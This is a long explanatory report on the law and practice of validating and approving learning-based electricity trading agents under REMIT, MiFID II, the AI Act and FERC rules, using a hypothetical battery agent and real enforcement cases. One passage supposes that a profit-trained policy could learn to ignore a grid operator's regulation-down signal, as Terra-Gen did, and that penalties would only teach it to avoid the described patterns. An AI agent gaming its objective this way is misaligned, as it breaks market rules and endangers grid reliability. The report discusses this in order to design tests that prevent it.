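# Validating, auditing and approving changes to learning-based trading agents in regulated electricity markets

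## How electricity is traded and what a learning agent does

A learning agent in electricity trading is software that places buy and sell orders using a policy, a rule that developers fit to past market data or simulated trading rather than write by hand. They can retrain the agent by fitting the policy again as newer data arrive. The agent trades in the wholesale market, where producers, suppliers and traders buy and sell electricity before it reaches homes and factories. The firm that runs it, which regulators call a market participant, is responsible for every order. In the European Union, the firm's obligations come chiefly from REMIT, the 2011 regulation on wholesale energy market integrity and transparency, which the EU revised in 2024. The firm needs evidence that a policy behaves acceptably before it trades, a procedure for changing it, a way to stop it, and records detailed enough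 for an outsider to reconstruct what it did. The difficulty of these tasks depends partly on the software and partly on the unusual properties of electricity.

### From the auction to the settlement bill

The power flowing into a grid has to match the power flowing out at every moment. A transmission system operator, the company that runs the high-voltage network, physically maintains this balance, but market participants arrange most of it in advance by trading in stages that get closer and closer to delivery.

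The day-ahead auction comes first and is the largest market. Firms submit bids and offers to an exchange for each period of the following day. The exchange clears them together and sets one price per period for each bidding zone, an area that is often a whole country. A producer that offered below the clearing price sells at the clearing price. On EPEX SPOT, one of Europe's largest power exchanges, the auction accounted for 654 of the 868 TWh traded in 2024, according to EPEX SPOT's *Annual Trading Results of 2024* (2025). Nearly all the rest was traded intraday.

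Wind and demand forecasts keep changing after the auction, and firms correct their positions in continuous intraday trading, which runs until shortly before delivery. The exchange keeps an order book for each product, a list of open offers to buy and sell, and matches two orders as soon as their prices meet. *Algorithmic Trading in Wholesale Energy Markets* (2024), from the Dutch regulator ACM, counts 168 hourly, half-hourly and quarter-hourly products per delivery day in the Netherlands. Exchanges also hold intraday auctions, but these are small so far. In *Share of volume traded in auctions and in continuous trading* (2025), a dataset from ACER, the EU agency that monitors energy markets, continuous trading made up 96% of the volume in Austria and 95% in Belgium after the auctions started in 2024.

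Balancing covers whatever gap remains. The system operator pays some plants and batteries to raise their output and others to lower it. Afterwards comes the bill. Each firm settles its imbalance, the difference between what it traded and what it physically delivered or took, at a price that nobody knew when the trading happened. For a solar plant, Abate, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-driven reinforcement learning for intraday photovoltaic trading*, write the imbalance in period t as

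$$e_t = G_t^{\text{actual}} - G_t^{\text{day-ahead}} - q_t^{\text{sold}} + q_t^{\text{bought}}$$

where the first two terms are the plant's output and its auction commitment, and the last two are its intraday trades. A plant that committed 8 MWh, produced 10 and sold another 1.5 intraday has 0.5 MWh left over and receives the imbalance price for it. If e is negative, the plant normally pays that price instead. Abate and colleagues put the yearly imbalance cost of a 10 MW Nordic plant that never corrects its position at roughly €50,000 to €165,000.

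Firms respond to this charge, and Koch and Hirth (2019), in *Short-term electricity trading for system balancing*, found strong evidence that they do so efficiently. The paper attributed a 17% fall in German balancing energy to the move to quarter-hour products alone. But when the imbalance price is below the market price, a firm can gain by selling power it does not have. Clean Energy Wire reported that shortfalls on three days in June 2019 forced German grid operators to use balancing energy for extended periods. The German regulator, Bundesnetzagentur, later fined two traders €200,000 and €175,000 for offering electricity that was not available (*Fines for manipulation of wholesale energy market*, 2021). By then it had also changed the price formula to tie the imbalance price more closely to market prices, with a mark-up when the system is short and a mark-down when it is long (Bundesnetzagentur,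 2020).

### An error of 5,787 megawatts

A mistaken order to sell electricity costs somebody money, as a mistaken order for shares does. It also commits the seller to put power on the grid at a particular hour, and other producers may switch off their plants because of that commitment.

On 23 November 2023 a trading firm, Kinect Energy Sweden, meant to buy power in Finland for the next day but instead offered to sell 5,787 MW in every hour at minus €500 per MWh, a price at which the seller pays the buyer. The offer equalled about half the generation expected in the country, and the auction price fell to minus €500 for ten hours. Council of the European Union's *Nordpool day-ahead market incident on 23 November 2023* (2023), a note from the Finnish delegation, records fears that the firm would walk away from its commitment and that real power stations would shut down rather than pay to run.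 Together, these would have left Finland far short of electricity for half a day in freezing weather. Fingrid, the grid operator, said in *Electricity market disruption over, production and consumption in balance* (2023) that the offer had threatened the stability of the Finnish system. Producers stayed available, however, and the firm bought back nearly everything it had sold.

The firm told the regulator that a human error had multiplied one wind farm's production forecast by a thousand, and that a stand-in trader who didn't know about the error had submitted the order, according to the newspaper Suomenmaa's article *Onko tässä mennyt kilowatit ja megawatit sekaisin?* ("Have kilowatts and megawatts been mixed up here?").

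If the whole offer cleared, the ten worst hours cost the firm about €29 million (5,787 MW × 10 hours × €500), and buying the same energy back at the €70 to €80 per MWh that intraday sellers were asking added about €4 million. Suomenmaa puts the total loss at about €50 million. At the intraday price ceiling of €10,000 per MWh, buying back those ten hours' energy would have cost nearly €580 million. ACER's *REMIT Quarterly* (2026) lists the case under REMIT's ban on market manipulation, with a proposed fine before the Finnish Market Court. Aviv (2026), a blog on energy-trading regulation, puts the proposed fine for the erroneous orders at €9.25 million.

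No learning agent was involved in this. However, a production forecast is the kind of input that a learning agent acts on without a trader to notice that it looks odd.

### One decision, from input to trade

The worked numbers from here on come from a hypothetical agent. It trades a 50 MW, 100 MWh battery in quarter-hour intraday products, and its developers retrain it every week. At full power the battery delivers 12.5 MWh per quarter-hour, so, ignoring losses, a full battery is empty after eight quarter-hours.

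Suppose it is 16:40 and the agent is considering the product for 18:00 to 18:15. Its inputs are the order book, where the highest bid is €118 per MWh and the lowest offer is €122; the battery's charge, 60 MWh; the firm's existing trades for that period, none; a price forecast for the evening; and the time left. *State Representation Matters in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of a learned controller for hydroelectric storage, concluded that such an agent needs the general level of prices, the current price's position relative to recent ones, and a short-term forecast to keep working when the market changes. The order book is hard to use directly as an input because it contains many orders and their number keeps changing. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Continuous Intraday Market Bidding* (Boukas, Ernst and colleagues, 2020) addressed this for a battery by describing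 the book in another form and letting the policy choose among high-level actions.

The policy turns these inputs into a recommendation. It may be a large neural network or something much simpler. Abate and colleagues mostly use a weighted sum, in which each input has a learned weight and the total is the volume to buy or sell. A person can read the weights and check whether they make economic sense. Suppose the example agent's policy recommends selling 15 MWh at €120 or better.

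The battery cannot deliver 15 MWh in a quarter-hour, so a pre-trade control, a check outside the policy, cuts the order to 12.5 MWh. Abate and colleagues set similar limits on their solar plant, which may sell no more than the surplus in its latest forecast or a separate cap, whichever is lower. The Finnish case shows why the cap is needed. An order based on a forecast a thousand times too high would pass the first limit, because that limit is calculated from the same forecast.

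The agent sends the exchange an order to sell 50 MW at €120. The order waits in the book until a buyer takes 20 MW, which is 5 MWh for €600. The agent lowers its price on the remaining 30 MW to €119, finds no buyer and cancels the order. It has made one submission, one amendment and one cancellation for one trade, so its order-to-trade ratio is 3. If the battery breaks down at 18:00, the firm is 5 MWh short, and at an imbalance price of €300 it pays €1,500 for power it sold for €600.

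One step in this chain uses learning, or two if the price forecast also comes from a trained model. The rest is conventional software and has the usual software faults. One firm told ACM that 95% of the problems it found in testing concerned communication between the algorithm and the trading platform.

### How much of the agent is learned

The simplest trading software follows fixed rules that a person writes and edits, such as "sell this volume if the price reaches €120". Many systems add a forecasting model, whose predictions of prices or wind output feed into fixed rules. Retraining that model changes the orders even though the rules stay the same. A trained policy replaces the written order rules with a learned mapping from inputs to orders. Its developers can freeze it at release, so that it doesn't change until the next release. The example agent works this way, with a new release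 each week. Other agents keep learning while they trade, adjusting their policies as results come in.

For whoever has to approve the software, the important distinction is between a frozen policy and one that keeps learning. A frozen policy stays the same as the version that passed the tests, whereas a policy that keeps learning differs at least slightly from the tested version as soon as it updates itself.

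Evidence on commercial use is thin but fairly consistent. ACM surveyed firms active in Dutch spot markets and heard from 15 that use or develop trading algorithms. In power, about nine of 12 firms used each of three types: programs that carry out a trader's decision, programs that generate signals, and programs that decide for themselves whether to trade. Firms used machine learning mainly in forecasting models that generate signals for a separate trading decision, though some power firms also used it, or were developing it, to make the trading decision itself. Only about a fifth of the firms ACM approached replied, and ACM did not examine the algorithms in depth, so the survey shows that such systems exist but not how common they are. *Elektrik ticareti algoritmalara geçiyor*, a later article in the Turkish newspaper Dünya, reports that the British supplier Octopus Energy has bought BD Energy,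 a Danish firm that trades in 15 countries with machine learning and forecasting models. That description could apply equally to forecasts that feed rules or to a trained policy.

Detailed public accounts of trained policies come mainly from research. Abate and colleagues repeatedly retrained their policies on records from 2021 to 2024 and beat a day-ahead-only strategy in all four Danish and Swedish zones they tried, but they used historical data, not live orders. Policies that learn while trading are even further from documented commercial use. The examples Abate and colleagues review are academic, including a 2023 framework for wind trading by Muñoz and colleagues. The methods typically assume that an agent can vary its action smoothly, so they do not naturally handle the yes-or-no choices involved in placing real orders.

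### How far automation has spread

Automated systems executed 44% of the volume on EPEX in 2020 and 70% in 2024, according to public analyses that ACER cites in its *REMIT Quarterly*. The order-to-trade ratio in continuous intraday electricity markets also rose roughly linearly between 2016 and 2025. ACER counts every submission, amendment and cancellation as an order, so a rising ratio means more messages for each trade. Nord Pool reports in *Ensuring SIDC Continuous Trading Stability Through Effective and Fair Corrective Measures* (2026) that order volumes on the shared European intraday platform have run well above the levels envisaged in its service agreements since 2024.

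None of these figures isolates learning agents. The 70% covers all algorithmic trading, from simple fixed rules to complex neural networks. The number of firms that trade by algorithm is also uncertain. Only 671 of 21,169 registered market participants have declared that they do, and ACER thinks this is far too few. Only 2,812 participants were active on organised marketplaces in the first quarter of 2026, and 671 is equivalent to nearly a quarter of that number. Even so, it seems low given that algorithms account for 70% of volume on a major exchange.

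### Who checks what

Validation is the gathering of evidence, before a policy is used, that it behaves as intended and within the rules. In change approval, someone with the authority to refuse reviews that evidence and decides whether a particular version may trade. The approved baseline is the last version that went through full testing and approval, and the firm compares later versions with it. A material change is one that may alter the algorithm's behaviour, risk or compliance, and it requires new testing and approval. In an audit, auditors check afterwards whether the firm followed its procedures and whether the records confirm this.

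In the firm that runs the example agent, developers build the policy and run the first tests. The trading desk defines the agent's purpose, sets its parameters and watches it trade. The risk department sets limits on volume, price and loss and challenges the developers' tests, while compliance looks for behaviour that could breach market rules. Risk and compliance must both sign off on a version before it goes live. Internal audit takes no part in building or approving the agent, because it must later review both processes.

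Some of the firms ACM interviewed have a second person check each algorithm, others require approval from compliance, IT and risk, and one has a standing committee for this. Thirteen of the 15 firms surveyed said they test after every change to an algorithm. That is manageable when a change means someone has edited the code, but the example agent gets a new policy every week, usually without any code edits.

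## What EU law requires of a firm that trades by algorithm

A firm that trades electricity by algorithm in the European Union has to comply with Article 5a of REMIT, which *Regulation (EU) 2024/1106* (2024) added. The article requires the firm to test, limit and monitor its trading systems, but it contains nothing about learning or retraining, so a firm whose trading policy changes every week has to work out for itself how these general duties apply. According to Bird & Bird's *Are you ready for REMIT II?*, a law firm's guide to the revision, the risk of erroneous orders from algorithms was one of the main reasons for the new rules, although every case of erroneous orders up to then appeared to involve human trading. If the firm also trades power futures, more detailed rules from financial law can also apply.

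### Whether the software counts as algorithmic trading

Article 2(18) of REMIT, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1227/2011* (2011), defines algorithmic trading as trading in wholesale energy products where a computer algorithm automatically determines individual parameters of an order, with limited or no human intervention. These parameters include whether to place the order, its timing, price and quantity, and how to manage it after submission. The definition excludes systems that only route orders to a marketplace, process orders without setting any parameter, confirm orders, or handle trades after execution.

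The example agent meets the definition of algorithmic trading because its policy places, reprices and cancels orders without human involvement. Software that only manages a trader's own order after submission also meets the definition.

The definition in Article 2(18) depends on what the algorithm determines, so it makes no difference whether a programmer wrote the rule or a computer fitted it to data. Nord Pool's *REMIT Best Practice* (2026), an industry report on compliance, likewise describes the scope as any program that reacts to market signals and decides on an order using "pre-defined parameters or machine learning". The report credits this description to ACER, although ACER's own lists of examples do not mention machine learning.

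Those lists appear in guidance that ACER (2024) wrote for national energy regulators, and they are not exhaustive. The scope includes tools that a firm builds for itself, stand-alone algorithms from vendors, however simple, and the execution algorithms that some exchanges offer, which may split a large order or redirect the unexecuted part to another venue. An exchange's standard order types are out of scope, including the iceberg order, which shows the market only part of its volume at a time. A trader who tells the exchange to show 5 MW of a 50 MW order at a time is therefore not trading by algorithm, as long as the 5 MW stays fixed. If software varies that amount in response to the market, the trading is in scope.

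Signal generators, programs that point out an opportunity to a trader, are also out of scope, because a person still has to check the suggestion and act on it. The earlier version of the list, in ACER's *Open letter on the notifications of algorithmic trading and direct electronic access* (2024), had no exception to this. The guidance, published five months later, added that a signal generator is in scope by default if it feeds an execution algorithm with no human in between. This matters for learning systems because ACM found that Dutch firms use machine learning mainly in forecasts that generate signals. A learned price forecast shown on a trader's screen is outside Article 5a, but if the firm connects it to software that sells whenever the market price exceeds the forecast, it becomes part of an algorithmic trading system and the firm has to test and control it accordingly.

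A harder case is the trader who approves every order with a click. If the example agent fills in an order to sell 50 MW at €120 and the trader only has to press "send", this might count, by ACER's reasoning, as a signal followed by a manual trade. ESMA, the EU's financial-markets regulator, reads the closely matching definition in financial law more strictly. According to JD Supra's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU*, ESMA considers trading algorithmic when an algorithm determines any individual parameter of the order, even where humans intervene. On that reading, the pre-filled price is enough to make the trade algorithmic. ESMA's view does not settle the meaning of REMIT, but a firm would need a good reason to read two such similar definitions differently. Notifying the regulator takes little effort, and a trader who approves dozens of orders an hour is probably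 not checking many of them. A firm that relies on the click to stay out of scope should at least be able to show how often the trader rejects an order.

### The duties in Article 5a

Article 5a(1) requires "effective systems and risk controls suitable to the business". A firm with one 50 MW battery does not need the organisation of a utility with thousands of megawatts, but its controls still have to work. The article gives no figures for these controls.

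The trading systems must be resilient and have enough capacity. The example agent's systems must therefore keep working when prices jump and the number of messages rises with them. The systems must also operate within appropriate thresholds and limits, such as the cap that cut the agent's order from 15 to 12.5 MWh. Finally, they must prevent erroneous orders, and the Finnish case showed why the firm needs at least some limits for this that do not depend on the agent's own forecasts.

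A firm's controls must also prevent erroneous orders and any other malfunction that could disrupt the market. The English wording of this duty is garbled and, read literally, it requires firms to have systems that may contribute to disorder. The matching sentence in the financial rules shows what the lawmakers meant.

The firm also needs controls to ensure that its trading systems comply with REMIT and with the rules of each exchange. The equivalent financial rule is narrower, because it requires controls to ensure that nobody can use the systems for a purpose contrary to the market-abuse rules. For hand-written software the difference may be small, because somebody usually intended what the code does. But a learned policy can arrive at a prohibited pattern of orders without anyone intending it, and REMIT's wording covers this case because it requires the systems themselves to comply. According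 to ACER's guidance, a firm can be liable for manipulation by its algorithm even when the behaviour results from poor design.

The firm must also ensure that its systems are "fully tested and properly monitored" so that they meet all the requirements above. A test that measures only profit is not enough, because it provides no evidence about limits, errors or market abuse. Article 5a does not specify when a firm must test again, but the duty is a continuing one, and it is hard to see how a system is fully tested if its central component is new and nobody has examined it. Nord Pool's report recommends new tests and a formal approval for every material change, which leaves the firm to decide whether a weekly retraining is material.

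A firm's business continuity arrangements must deal with any failure of its trading systems. In its report, Nord Pool interprets this as procedures for outages and cyber incidents, backup systems, clear roles for staff, and regular tests of all these. If the example agent fails, it can leave open positions as well as open orders. If the software stops at 17:00 after selling 50 MW for the evening, the firm is still committed to deliver, and someone has to know what the agent sold and be able to buy it back by hand.

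Article 5a(2) also requires the firm to notify the national energy regulator of its algorithmic trading. The regulator may then ask, once or regularly, for a description of the trading strategies, the parameters and limits, the main compliance and risk controls, and the details of testing. The firm must keep records of these matters for five years, and the records must be good enough for the regulator to monitor compliance with REMIT. A firm that retrains its agent weekly would produce about 260 policies in that time. The article does not expressly require a copy of each, but a firm that kept only the latest description could hardly explain an order from three years earlier.

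According to Nord Pool's report, a firm that buys a trading algorithm from a vendor stays fully responsible for what the algorithm does in the market, and an exchange's technical approval of the product does not show that it complies with REMIT. The firm therefore needs people who understand the product well enough to challenge the vendor's tests.

### Notification, and how few firms have done it

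The duty to notify took effect on 7 May 2024. Most firms notify by updating their entry in CEREMP, the European register of energy market participants, which informs both the national regulator and ACER. Firms registered in Italy and Romania notify the national regulator directly, and this counts as notice to ACER too. The firm must give notice that it engages in algorithmic trading, but Article 5a(2) does not require a separate notice for each algorithm or retrained policy.

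Under REMIT, an exchange member provides direct electronic access when it lets another firm send orders electronically under the member's trading code. The member must notify that it provides this access and keep records about it for five years. In ACER's view, the client does not have to notify this access, but it is still a market participant and has to register. If the client's software sets the parameters of the orders, the client is also trading by algorithm and should notify that it does so. A firm that submits its own orders through rented online software is not providing direct electronic access. ACER has found that some firms fill in the register fields for these notifications incorrectly.

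By early 2026, only 671 of the 21,169 registered participants had declared algorithmic trading. Many registered firms are inactive, so a better comparison is with the 1,655 that traded intraday electricity in the first quarter of 2026. If all 671 were among them, which is unlikely, about 41% of intraday traders had declared algorithmic trading.

ACER considers the number far too low and warns that failing to notify may breach REMIT. The extent of under-reporting cannot be calculated from these figures, because a few large firms can produce most of the automated volume on an exchange, and a firm that uses only signal generators or iceberg orders has nothing to notify. The count may also miss some of the firms that notify a national regulator directly. It does not distinguish learning agents from other algorithms, because a firm ticks the same box for a simple rule as for a neural network.

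### When financial-market rules apply as well

The EU's main law on financial trading is MiFID II (*Directive 2014/65/EU*, 2014). Its Article 17 covers algorithmic trading and was the model for much of Article 5a. The detailed requirements are in RTS 6 (*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589*, 2016). Whether these rules apply to an electricity trader depends on what it trades and what kind of firm it is.

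MiFID II covers financial instruments, which it lists in an annex. Day-ahead and intraday contracts, known as spot contracts, are not on the list. A power future fixes a price now for electricity over a later period, such as a month or a year. It is a financial instrument if the parties settle it in cash, or if either of them may choose to.

Whether a future that can end in physical delivery is a financial instrument depends on where it trades. It is one if it trades on a regulated market or a multilateral trading facility, both of which match orders by fixed rules. It is also one if it trades on an organised trading facility, where the operator has some discretion over matching, unless it is a wholesale energy product that the parties must settle physically. Two contracts for the same electricity in the same month can therefore fall under different rules if one trades on an exchange and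 the other on a broker's platform. A physical contract traded outside all these venues is a financial instrument only if it has the characteristics of other derivatives and does not serve commercial purposes.

REMIT applies in all these cases because its definition of wholesale energy products includes electricity derivatives wherever firms trade them. Article 5a(4) does not affect the duties under MiFID II, so a firm that trades power futures by algorithm may have to comply with both regimes for the same order.

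Article 17 applies to investment firms, which need authorisation from a financial regulator. Many energy companies avoid that requirement through an exemption in Article 2(1)(j) for firms that trade commodity derivatives on their own account. The trading must be ancillary to the group's main business, which must not be investment services, banking or market-making in commodity derivatives. If the regulator asks, the firm must explain why it considers the trading ancillary. The firm also must not use a high-frequency technique, which roughly means very fast infrastructure combined with automatic decisions and a high message rate. A firm that relies on the exemption should check this last condition when it retrains an agent for futures, since the new policy may amend its orders far more often than the old one did.

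Under Article 1(5), an exempt firm must still comply with paragraphs 1 to 6 of Article 17 if it is a member or participant of a regulated market or a multilateral trading facility. A utility that trades futures by algorithm as a member of a futures exchange must therefore have the Article 17 controls even though it is not an investment firm. If the utility is not a member or participant and trades through a bank's direct electronic access, Article 1(5) does not apply, but the bank must vet the utility, set limits on its trading and monitor its orders.

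It is less clear whether such an exempt member must follow RTS 6 in every detail. Article 1(5) does not mention Article 17(7), which is the legal basis for RTS 6 and refers to requirements on investment firms. But paragraphs 1 to 6 of Article 17 do apply, and RTS 6 specifies what they mean. The cautious course is to follow RTS 6, or to get the financial regulator's view before departing from it.

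The example agent trades only intraday spot products, so its firm has to comply only with Article 5a. If the firm let the agent hedge next month's revenue with futures on a regulated market, other rules would apply and the firm's duties would become more specific, as the table shows.

| Matter | REMIT Article 5a | MiFID II Article 17 and RTS 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Effective systems and risk controls; no set structure | Formal governance with clear lines of accountability; rules on staffing and on the role of compliance |
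| Testing | Systems "fully tested"; no method | A set methodology, conformance tests with the venue, a test environment apart from live trading, and stress tests at twice the peak volumes of the past six months |
| First use | No specific rule | Controlled deployment within preset limits |
| Limits on orders | "Appropriate" thresholds and limits | Price collars and maximum order values, volumes and message numbers |
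| Stopping the algorithm | No specific rule | A kill function that can cancel all unexecuted orders at once |
| Monitoring | Systems "properly monitored" | Real-time alerts within five seconds, continuous post-trade controls and automated surveillance for market abuse |
| Periodic review | No interval | A self-assessment every year |
| IT resilience | Resilient systems with sufficient capacity | Detailed duties under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act |
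| Market-making | No specific rule | A written agreement with the venue to quote for a set share of trading hours |
| Notification | National energy regulator and ACER | The firm's home financial regulator and the venue's |
| Records | Five years | Records sufficient for supervision; for high-frequency trading, a time-sequenced record of every order |

The market-making row can apply to a firm that never planned to make markets. Under Article 17(4), a firm pursues a market-making strategy if it simultaneously posts firm buy and sell quotes of comparable size and at competitive prices, and so regularly provides liquidity. An agent in a futures market might start doing this if it learns to earn the spread between its buy and sell prices.

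A firm subject only to Article 5a may use methods other than those in the right-hand column. Even so, RTS 6 is the obvious place to look for the meaning of "effective", and the industry already looks there. Nord Pool's report takes price collars and order limits from it and recommends a kill function. However, the report describes credit risk monitoring as unnecessary in wholesale energy, on the grounds that positions are typically smaller than in financial trading and settle quickly. RTS 6 also dates from 2016 and has no separate rules for a policy that changes through retraining, which limits its use for the example agent.

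### Guidance that does not bind the firm

Article 5a is so short that firms depend on documents that explain it, none of which has the force of law. ACER describes its guidance as non-binding and "deliberately drafted in non-legal terms". ACER wrote it for national regulators, to help them apply REMIT consistently, and confirmed in 2026 that the December 2024 edition remained valid. These regulators also investigate breaches of REMIT, so a firm that departs from the guidance should expect to have to justify its own reading of REMIT, in court if necessary.

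The briefing that ESMA (2026) published in February has a similar status in financial law. It is written for the national authorities that supervise firms under MiFID II, and covers pre-trade controls, governance, testing, the outsourcing of trading systems and some considerations on the use of AI. CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, a law firm's summary, notes that authorities do not even have to state whether they will follow the briefing, as they normally do for ESMA's guidelines under "comply or explain". CMS nevertheless advises firms to treat it as a clear statement of what supervisors expect, and Linklaters' *MiFID II* reports that ESMA encourages firms to check their compliance against it. The briefing is not directly relevant to a firm that trades only spot power, but it is the closest thing to an official EU view on AI in algorithmic trading, and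 an energy regulator faced with a learning agent may well consult it.

Nord Pool's report has the least formal authority but the most practical detail. Nineteen energy companies, including Statkraft, RWE and Vattenfall, contributed to the April 2026 edition, as did a Nordic traders' association. The report states that it is not legal advice and that a firm can comply with REMIT in other ways. Its contributors have an interest in manageable rules, and it warns that too much governance could keep smaller firms out of the market. Its leniency on any point is therefore weak evidence of what a regulator would accept. Its stricter recommendations carry more weight, because a firm will struggle to argue that a control is impractical when its competitors have jointly recommended it.

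### Whether the AI Act reaches a trading agent

The EU AI Act, a 2024 regulation, imposes duties such as risk management, logging and human oversight on AI systems that it classes as high-risk. One of the high-risk categories in its Annex III covers AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A trained policy probably counts as an AI system under the Act, but it falls into this category only if it is a safety component.

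On the most natural reading of the Act, the example agent is not a safety component of critical infrastructure. The recitals describe these components as systems that directly protect the infrastructure, or people and property, but that the infrastructure does not need in order to function. Examples include fire-alarm controls in data centres and systems that monitor water pressure. The agent is meant to trade electricity profitably, not to protect infrastructure, people or property.

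A trading agent could arguably count as a safety component, because the Act's general definition also includes a component whose failure endangers health, safety or property. An agent could make a mistake like the Finnish one, which Fingrid saw as a threat to the power system's stability. But the category depends on what the system is intended for, and a bad order endangers people only indirectly, through the responses of other producers and the grid operator. The argument is stronger for trading software that also has a protective function, such as deciding when to disconnect the battery's overheating cells. The firm should assess that function separately from the trading.

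Under the Act's original 2024 timetable, the duties for this category were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest. A firm with a borderline system should therefore take the date from the Act as amended.

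## What regulators in the United States, Britain and Australia require

In the United States, Britain and Australia, wholesale electricity trading rules apply to software through general duties on the firm that runs it, such as the duty to give the grid operator accurate information. US and British energy regulators published non-binding advice on AI in trading in 2026. Australia's bidding rules do not mention AI, but they may be the hardest for a firm with a learned policy to comply with, because they require a specific reason for every changed bid.

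### Tariffs and conduct rules in the United States

The example agent trades on an exchange, but in much of the United States the firm would send its offers to the grid operator instead. These operators (independent system operators or regional transmission organizations) run both the grid and auctions for electricity. Each has a tariff, a rulebook that sets out what an offer must contain, what a battery must do once the operator accepts its offer, and what the owner pays if the battery fails to comply. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate wholesale sales of electricity, approves and enforces the tariffs. Most sales on the main Texas grid are outside its jurisdiction.

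FERC also sets market behavior rules, 18 CFR 35.41, for sellers that it allows to charge market prices. The first rule, as reproduced by FindLaw, requires a seller in an organised market to operate its plant, declare outages and bid in line with that market's rules. A seller that breaks those rules can therefore also be in breach of federal regulation.

The second rule covers communications with FERC, grid operators, transmission providers and the market monitors that watch for abuse. The seller must give accurate information and must not submit false or misleading information or omit anything material, "unless Seller exercises due diligence to prevent such occurrences". The neighbouring rule on reporting prices to index publishers prohibits "knowingly" submitting false information, but the communications rule does not contain that word. A seller can therefore break that rule by accident,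 and its defence depends on the checks it made beforehand.

*FERC Settlements Reflect Enforcement Focus on Generators' Failure to Provide Value*, a summary by the law firm McGuireWoods, describes a case involving two neighbouring gas-fired units in New York. The owner modified one of them in July 2021, and from then on the other lost 2.7 MW of output whenever both ran on gas. The owner's capacity figure was correct when calculated in September 2020, but it did not reflect this later loss. In April 2026 the owners admitted breaking the tariff and the communications rule, and agreed to pay a penalty of $185,000 and return $626,642.

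The same thing could easily happen to the example agent. Suppose the battery's cells age until it holds 92 MWh, while the software that prepares its offers still uses 100 MWh. Weekly retraining would not correct the error if the figure is in a settings file outside the policy. To show due diligence, the firm would need to regularly compare such settings with the physical plant and keep the results.

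Firms also commonly get into trouble over outage reports. According to JD Supra's *Avoiding Enforcement Risk*, a firm called Green Mountain admitted giving the New England grid operator false or misleading information about outages. It agreed to pay a $32,500 penalty, repay about $95,000 plus interest, and undergo at least two years of compliance monitoring.

In a more serious case, which McGuireWoods also describes, FERC staff found that Terra-Gen had broken the California operator's tariff, the communications rule and the ban on market manipulation. The operator had selected Terra-Gen's batteries to provide "regulation down", a service in which a battery stands ready to take power from the grid when the operator signals. Staff found that when high prices made taking that power expensive, Terra-Gen avoided it by claiming outages without a legitimate basis or by switching off the system through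 which the operator controlled the batteries. Terra-Gen paid a charge for not following the signal but was still better off financially. The company paid a penalty of $4.95 million and gave up $681,007 in profit. It admitted the tariff and communications breaches but neither admitted nor denied manipulation.

A policy trained only on profit could arrive at the same strategy. Suppose the example battery has a regulation-down award and the operator signals it to take 12.5 MWh at $900 per MWh, which it can sell later for $100 per MWh. Following the signal costs $10,000. If the charge for ignoring it is $2,000, the policy saves $8,000 by dropping out. Terra-Gen's settlement quotes an executive's email describing the plan, but a trained policy would leave no such email. The simplest protection is to give the agent no means of declaring an outage or disconnecting the operator's control, leaving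 both to a person.

The last of the market behavior rules requires the seller to keep for five years all data and information "upon which it billed the prices it charged", along with the prices it reported to index publishers. It is unclear how much of a learning agent this covers. In an auction, the seller bills the clearing price, which the operator calculates from everyone's offers, so on a narrow reading the seller could comply by keeping its settlement statements. A broader reading would include the offers and whatever produced them.

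### FERC staff's advice on AI in trading

FERC's enforcement staff addressed AI in trading for the first time in the 2026 Report on Enforcement, published on 19 November 2026 in docket AD07-13-020. The discussion of AI is on pages 67 to 69, in an addendum on compliance that staff wrote after market participants asked for more guidance. *For The First Time, FERC Provides Compliance Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, describes the advice in detail.

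This is staff guidance, not a rule. The cover of FERC's *2025 Report on Enforcement* (2025), the previous edition, states that the report is a staff product and does not necessarily reflect the views of the Commission. The law firm Baker Botts notes that only a federal court can finally decide a contested manipulation case, with a jury if the defendant asks for one. But the staff who wrote the guidance also conduct the investigations. Baker Botts warns that a company that never considered the guidance may appear to have a weak compliance programme, and suggests either adopting each recommendation or deciding that it does not apply. A company that decides a recommendation does not apply would be wise to record why.

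Staff hold that existing rules and tariffs apply in full to a firm that uses AI. Relying on AI is no defence to a charge of manipulation. Intent must still be proved, and staff will look for it in how people trained and monitored the system. Staff also accept that AI, combined with a strong compliance programme, may improve market integrity.

They recommend that firms routinely back-test and audit the strategies that AI generates. Back-testing means running a strategy on historical market data to see what it would have done. According to Baker Botts, it helps to identify manipulative inputs, and a follow-up audit helps the firm find the cause and confirm that it has fixed the problem. The example agent would need these checks at least weekly, since each retraining can produce a new strategy. A back-test would have caught the regulation-down strategy only if someone had counted how often the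 battery dropped out, because the strategy looks like an improvement in the profit figures.

Staff also want firms to tell all traders and other personnel that market rules still apply when AI is involved. Training should cover AI's particular risks and make clear that the firm is still responsible for trades that AI directed or recommended. This matters most for the people who monitor the agent, who might otherwise assume that a strategy is acceptable because the software passed its tests.

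A more ambitious recommendation is that firms train their models to recognise and avoid potentially manipulative strategies, for example by using trade data from past settlements and enforcement actions. This will be difficult for a policy like the example agent's, because published settlements mostly describe conduct in words and give few individual orders, and a handful of cases is very little data for training a neural network. A firm can more easily turn each case into a test. For example, it could simulate a day on which dropping out of a regulation-down award is profitable, and reject any policy that drops out. It could also penalise such behaviour heavily in the score that the policy learns to maximise, but the policy would then learn to avoid only the patterns that the firm had described.

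Staff advise firms to keep the prompts and instructions used to train the AI. Baker Botts adds that these may count as trade data under existing retention rules, including the five-year rule in 18 CFR 35.41. This depends on the broader reading of "data and information" in the rule. The word "prompts" suggests that staff had language models in mind. The example agent has no prompts, and the nearest equivalents are the objective its developers set, its training data and simulator, and the settings of each training run. These records are the most direct evidence of what the firm wanted the policy to do, so a firm that expects to argue about intent should keep them whether or not the five-year rule covers them.

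Finally, staff warn about inadvertent misuse, in which AI uses or discloses information in breach of FERC's rules or a tariff. Their example concerns the Standards of Conduct, which prevent a transmission company from favouring an affiliate that trades electricity. Suppose a utility group keeps its data in one place and a developer trains the trading arm's price forecast on all of it, including unpublished plans for line maintenance. The trading arm would then benefit from the plans even if no trader saw them. The firm can prevent this more reliably by controlling which data the training software can read than by warning its employees.

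### Where futures regulation begins

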